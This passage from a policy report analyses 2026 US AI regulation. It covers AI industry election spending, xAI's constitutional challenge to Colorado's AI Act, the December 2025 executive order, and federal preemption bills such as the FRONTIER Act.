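The companies and investors with the most at stake have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. It reported raising $125 million that year. Meta put $20 million into its own California committee.

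In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which was still awaiting Hochul's decision. She signed it the next month in its weaker form. Nobody outside her office can say whether the threat influenced her, but other legislators thinking of sponsoring such a bill had seen it.

Wilson's theory easily explains why rich companies spend money to avoid regulation, but it less easily explains why Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic would have to comply with those safeguards itself. It may expect them to cost its rivals more, or its leaders may believe what they say about the risks.

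The early contests gave neither side a clear victory. In North Carolina's March primary, a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress, who narrowly won renomination. In Illinois the same month, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. Much of the advertising was about other subjects, such as immigration, so the results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI laws.

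## Court challenges and federal attempts to override state law

Opponents have fought algorithmic discrimination laws mainly in court and frontier laws mainly in Congress. Algorithmic discrimination laws raise constitutional questions about race, sex and speech, and they cover so many businesses that one of them will probably sue. Frontier laws don't mention race or sex, and most of the companies they cover have accepted them. The main federal objection to frontier laws is that Congress, not the states, should make such rules.

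### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026, xAI asked the federal court in Denver to stop Colorado from enforcing its 2024 act, which was due to take effect that June. xAI makes Grok, a general chatbot, and expected the act to treat it as a developer. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, reports xAI's claims that the act compels speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague, and violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

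On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. Three days later the court suspended the case at the parties' request, so no judge has assessed any of the claims.

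### Compelled speech

xAI's first argument is that the duty to prevent discrimination would change what Grok says. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* quotes its complaint that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". The company relies on two Supreme Court decisions. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as expression, and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

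The argument is strongest for Grok's answers to the public on disputed subjects. But the 2024 act's duty applied to systems that made or substantially influenced decisions about people. If the Denver retailer used Grok to rank applicants, the ranking would be part of a hiring decision. States can forbid discriminatory hiring even when the employer does it with words, such as a "White Applicants Only" sign. A court might well have upheld the duty for hiring tools.

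This argument doesn't threaten SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law restricts the content of a model's output. xAI's other speech argument could threaten them, because it is an objection to the disclosures that Colorado required about discrimination risks.

Courts usually review compelled speech strictly, but they are more lenient about facts that a business must tell its customers. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. xAI says Colorado's disclosures were neither factual nor uncontroversial. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* quotes the company as calling the assessment of discrimination risk an "inherently subjective exercise".

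The federal appeals court that covers California accepted similar arguments in 2024, when it ruled against parts of two California laws. One made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the other made websites assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court objected that both made companies give opinions on contested subjects. It had earlier let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines.

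SB 53 falls between these cases. Some of the disclosures it requires are plainly factual, such as a model's release date or the theft of its weights. A summary of catastrophic risk involves more judgement, and a developer could argue that experts disagree about that subject at least as much as about bias.

California has a good defense against a claim that SB 53 unconstitutionally compels speech, because the act asks a developer to describe its own thresholds, tests and results without adopting the state's view of them. The act also concerns weapons and cyberattacks, not which lawful opinions people may read. Critics consider the developer's freedom to write its own framework the act's main weakness, but it would help the state in court. The same reasoning applies to the RAISE Act. If a court struck down part of either law, it would probably be the requirement for risk summaries rather than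 the one for incident reports.

Colorado's 2026 notices are easier to defend in court than either, because a statement like "We used an automated ranking" gives a fact about a transaction, and lenders have sent similar letters for fifty years.

### Equal protection

The 2024 act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI argued that the exemption created a race-based double standard without a compelling justification, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department made the same objection and argued more broadly that the act unlawfully required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact.

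The exemption was vulnerable because the Supreme Court, in its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, said that a general wish to remedy past discrimination by society doesn't justify racial classifications. Colorado could have replied that the act itself classified nobody and only declined to impose a new duty on private diversity programmes, which older anti-discrimination law still covered. A court that rejected this reply could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

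The Justice Department's broader objection is that a state can't make companies avoid disparate impact. If that is right, the Illinois ban on AI with discriminatory effects is also open to legal challenge, and so is part of Title VII. The Supreme Court has not issued a ruling that broad.

Neither objection applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic harm and give no group a preference.

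### Interstate commerce and vagueness

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against it or unduly burden it. xAI, a Nevada company based in Palo Alto with no offices in Colorado, complained that the act applied even if its system affected only one Colorado resident.

This claim could be made against any state AI law, but it is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of those pigs were raised in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it affects conduct in other states. Colorado's act treated local and outside companies alike, and so do the frontier laws. New York and Illinois are slightly more exposed than California because most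 of the laboratories they regulate are headquartered in California.

Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports xAI's claim that the act was vague and invited arbitrary enforcement because it did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". The act defined the first two terms at some length but did not define the third, so a company that wanted to use the diversity exemption might reasonably have been unsure how far back "historical" went.

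Courts tolerate a good deal of vagueness in business regulation, though less when a law affects speech. SB 53 is less exposed to a vagueness challenge because its thresholds are numerical and developers write most of the standards they must meet. It is most vulnerable on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on "unreasonable" risk, which would have been a more likely target for a challenge.

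### The repeal and the April order

Suspending the case spared Attorney General Phil Weiser from defending an act that legislators were about to rewrite, and it gave xAI protection without having to prove its claims. Colorado enacted the replacement 17 days later, omitting the duty of care and the diversity exemption.

A court normally dismisses a challenge to a law that no longer exists. But Jones Walker explains that the order of 27 April also covers "replacement legislation", so it now holds back enforcement of the 2026 act. xAI may amend its complaint, and it has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The deadline is 17 December if the vote of 19 November counts as final adoption, but it could be later if the 28 days start only when the state publishes the rules.

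The order delays enforcement and also rules out later penalties for violations committed during the delay. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the attorney general can't penalise or investigate any violation that occurs on or before the fourteenth day after the ruling on xAI's motion. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the Denver retailer would never face a penalty for running a hiring round without notices that January, but a missing notice on 16 March would be punishable.

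Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) adds that the joint motion included a promise not to act against xAI. Jones Walker and Bloomberg Government describe the order itself without limiting it to one company. An injunction might protect fewer businesses than the order does, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that federal courts generally can't block enforcement of a law against people who aren't part of the case. Even if xAI wins its motion for an injunction, the state could therefore still enforce the law against the retailer.

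The order also doesn't protect the retailer from applicants who sue under older discrimination law, and the ban on certain indemnity clauses still applies from January. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won November's election for attorney general. xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so she will inherit the case and the order.

xAI would have a harder case against the new act. It might first have to show that the act applies to it at all, since the maker of a general model often isn't a developer under the act. The equal protection claim has lost its main target. What remains is an attack on notices and vendor documents, and on the meaning of "materially influence". The state spent several months and three versions of the rules on that phrase, which helps xAI's argument that it was unclear, though the finished rules now give companies some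 guidance.

### No known suit against a frontier law

No one appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315 in court by early December 2026, although a recent filing could have gone unnoticed.

xAI is covered by SB 53 and is plainly willing to sue. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it had already gone to court over state AI regulation in December 2025. That suit was against California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data whatever the size of the model. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The refusal is mildly encouraging for SB 53, but a summary of data is closer to plain fact than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

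The simplest explanation for why xAI hasn't challenged SB 53 is that the law burdens it less than AB 2013 does. SB 53 requires xAI to publish a framework that it can write itself, while AB 2013 requires it to disclose information about data that it regards as a trade secret. By the same reasoning, the Illinois audit requirement is the most likely target among the frontier laws, because a developer has to pay for the audit and open its records to an outsider. The audits don't start until 2028, so companies have little reason to sue yet.

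### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The only state law it names is Colorado's 2024 act, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That could happen if a state demanded equal outcomes even where accurate predictions differed between groups. But Colorado's act covered only unlawful differences, so a company with good evidence for its model would have had a defence.

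A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one gives instructions to federal agencies:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or compel disclosures that violate the First Amendment.
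- States on the list lose some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

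The FTC's task targets laws like Colorado's first act. The FCC's task could affect the frontier laws most, since they require disclosures about models. Neither agency is likely to be able to do much alone, because the FCC's authority is over communications networks and an FTC policy statement gives the agency's opinion without binding a court.

The list was due on 11 March 2026. In a newsletter that May, Jenner & Block noted that Commerce still hadn't published it. The delay holds up both the broadband penalty, which depends on the list, and the FCC's deadline, which runs from the list's publication. The task force can still sue without the list, because it may challenge any state AI law that the federal attorney general considers unlawful.

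States objected to the threat to their funding. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Weiser threatened to sue and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also pushed back. Federal officials have continued to cite Colorado's first act since its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July federal proposal that singled out the act two months after the repeal.

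The order also calls for White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. They must not propose overriding states' child safety laws, most of their data-centre rules, or their rules on government use of AI. These exceptions don't cover frontier safety or discrimination laws, so the bill could override both.

### What each proposal in Congress would displace

The bills in Congress have become narrower. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have suspended both kinds of state law without replacing them. Later drafts mostly leave deployer laws alone and copy the frontier laws into federal law.

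| Measure | State frontier laws | State deployer laws | Federal duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Seeks to displace | Seeks to displace | None on companies | In force, but binds only federal agencies |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Displace | Displace | None | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Keep unless they conflict | Keep unless they conflict | Audits for political bias, among others | Draft |
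| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Displace for three years | Keep rules on use | Frameworks, release reports, audits every six months | Draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displace, with no end date | Keep | Frameworks, reports, audits, emergency orders | In committee |
| Rep. Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Displace only the weaker ones | Not reported | Adds wider incident reporting | Unpublished |
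| White House accord, September 2026 | Keep | Keep | None; the promises are voluntary | Signed, not enforceable |

Blackburn's draft is the only one of these that borrows from algorithmic discrimination laws. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026), it would require audits of "high-risk" systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Colorado's 2024 act also used the term "high-risk", but it addressed discrimination based on race, sex and similar traits.

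The Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI but let them regulate its use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three frontier laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The article's headline overstates the draft's reach, because general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would have stayed in place, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

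The sponsors then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but it is considerably stricter. Four differences stand out:

- A loss of control over a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.
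- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed outside bodies would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- Breaking the disclosure or audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A breach that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, against $1 million for a single violation in California.
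- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

In exchange, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts aren't "new". A court would probably adopt the sponsors' reading, since the clause also bars states from enforcing such laws. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

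Some state protections for AI workers would probably survive because employee reports aren't among the three subjects. SB 53's whistleblower rules could stay, as could most of Connecticut's frontier section. California's suit against OpenAI could also continue, since it relies on general consumer-protection and nuisance law.

The bill would leave almost all of Colorado's act intact. It expressly lets states regulate deployers, provided they put no substantive duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models. A hiring-tool vendor might cite that condition to challenge its duty to document the tool. But the bill bans only state rules on catastrophic risk and safety incidents, so it would not cover a requirement to disclose, for example, that a tool lowers the scores of applicants with career breaks.

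By September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte told a conference that month that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On 1 December Lau and colleagues cited a report that Trahan was preparing a version that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Under that version, Illinois could keep any part of its audit that went further than the federal rules. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so whichever version goes forward will have to be introduced in the next Congress.

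### OpenAI's request and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules would serve the same purpose as the state frontier laws. The preemption clause would determine whether they also displace those laws, because a federal rule can set either a minimum that states may exceed or a single standard that bars stricter state rules.

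Twenty days later, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026) and other outlets report that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The president called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

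The accord resembles the Illinois law but has no penalties, and none of its reported terms concerns employers, lenders or applicants. A state could still sue a company for deception if it falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls. In California, the statement might also violate SB 53.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a national rule say that differing state laws slow American companies down. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the Obernolte–Trahan bills, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues that delay makes the problem worse because each new state law is one more for Congress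 to override.

Deployers face a patchwork of rules. A retailer with shops in Denver, Chicago and Los Angeles has to comply with a different rule in each city. But the main bills would leave those rules in place and replace the frontier laws, which are already much alike. Developers can manage the differences between the frontier laws, such as a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day one in California.

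There are better arguments for federal frontier rules. Unlike California's emergency office, a federal office can see classified intelligence about weapons and hostile governments, and it can order a laboratory anywhere in the country to stop. A catastrophe would also cross state borders, so it is odd for voters in three states to set the precautions for everyone.

One argument for state action is that states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress hasn't. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers have been "a backstop for tech accountability" over the past two decades. Another argument is that states learn from each other's mistakes. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act, introduced less than a week after OpenAI's part in the attack became public, avoids that gap.

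A federal rule also depends on who runs the federal government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set the minimum requirements, license the outside reviewers and decide whether to suspend a model. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but if a future commerce secretary wrote weak requirements, the states couldn't add stronger ones on the same subjects. Trahan's revision would let them, but some developers would then have to answer to both a federal reviewer and an Illinois auditor.
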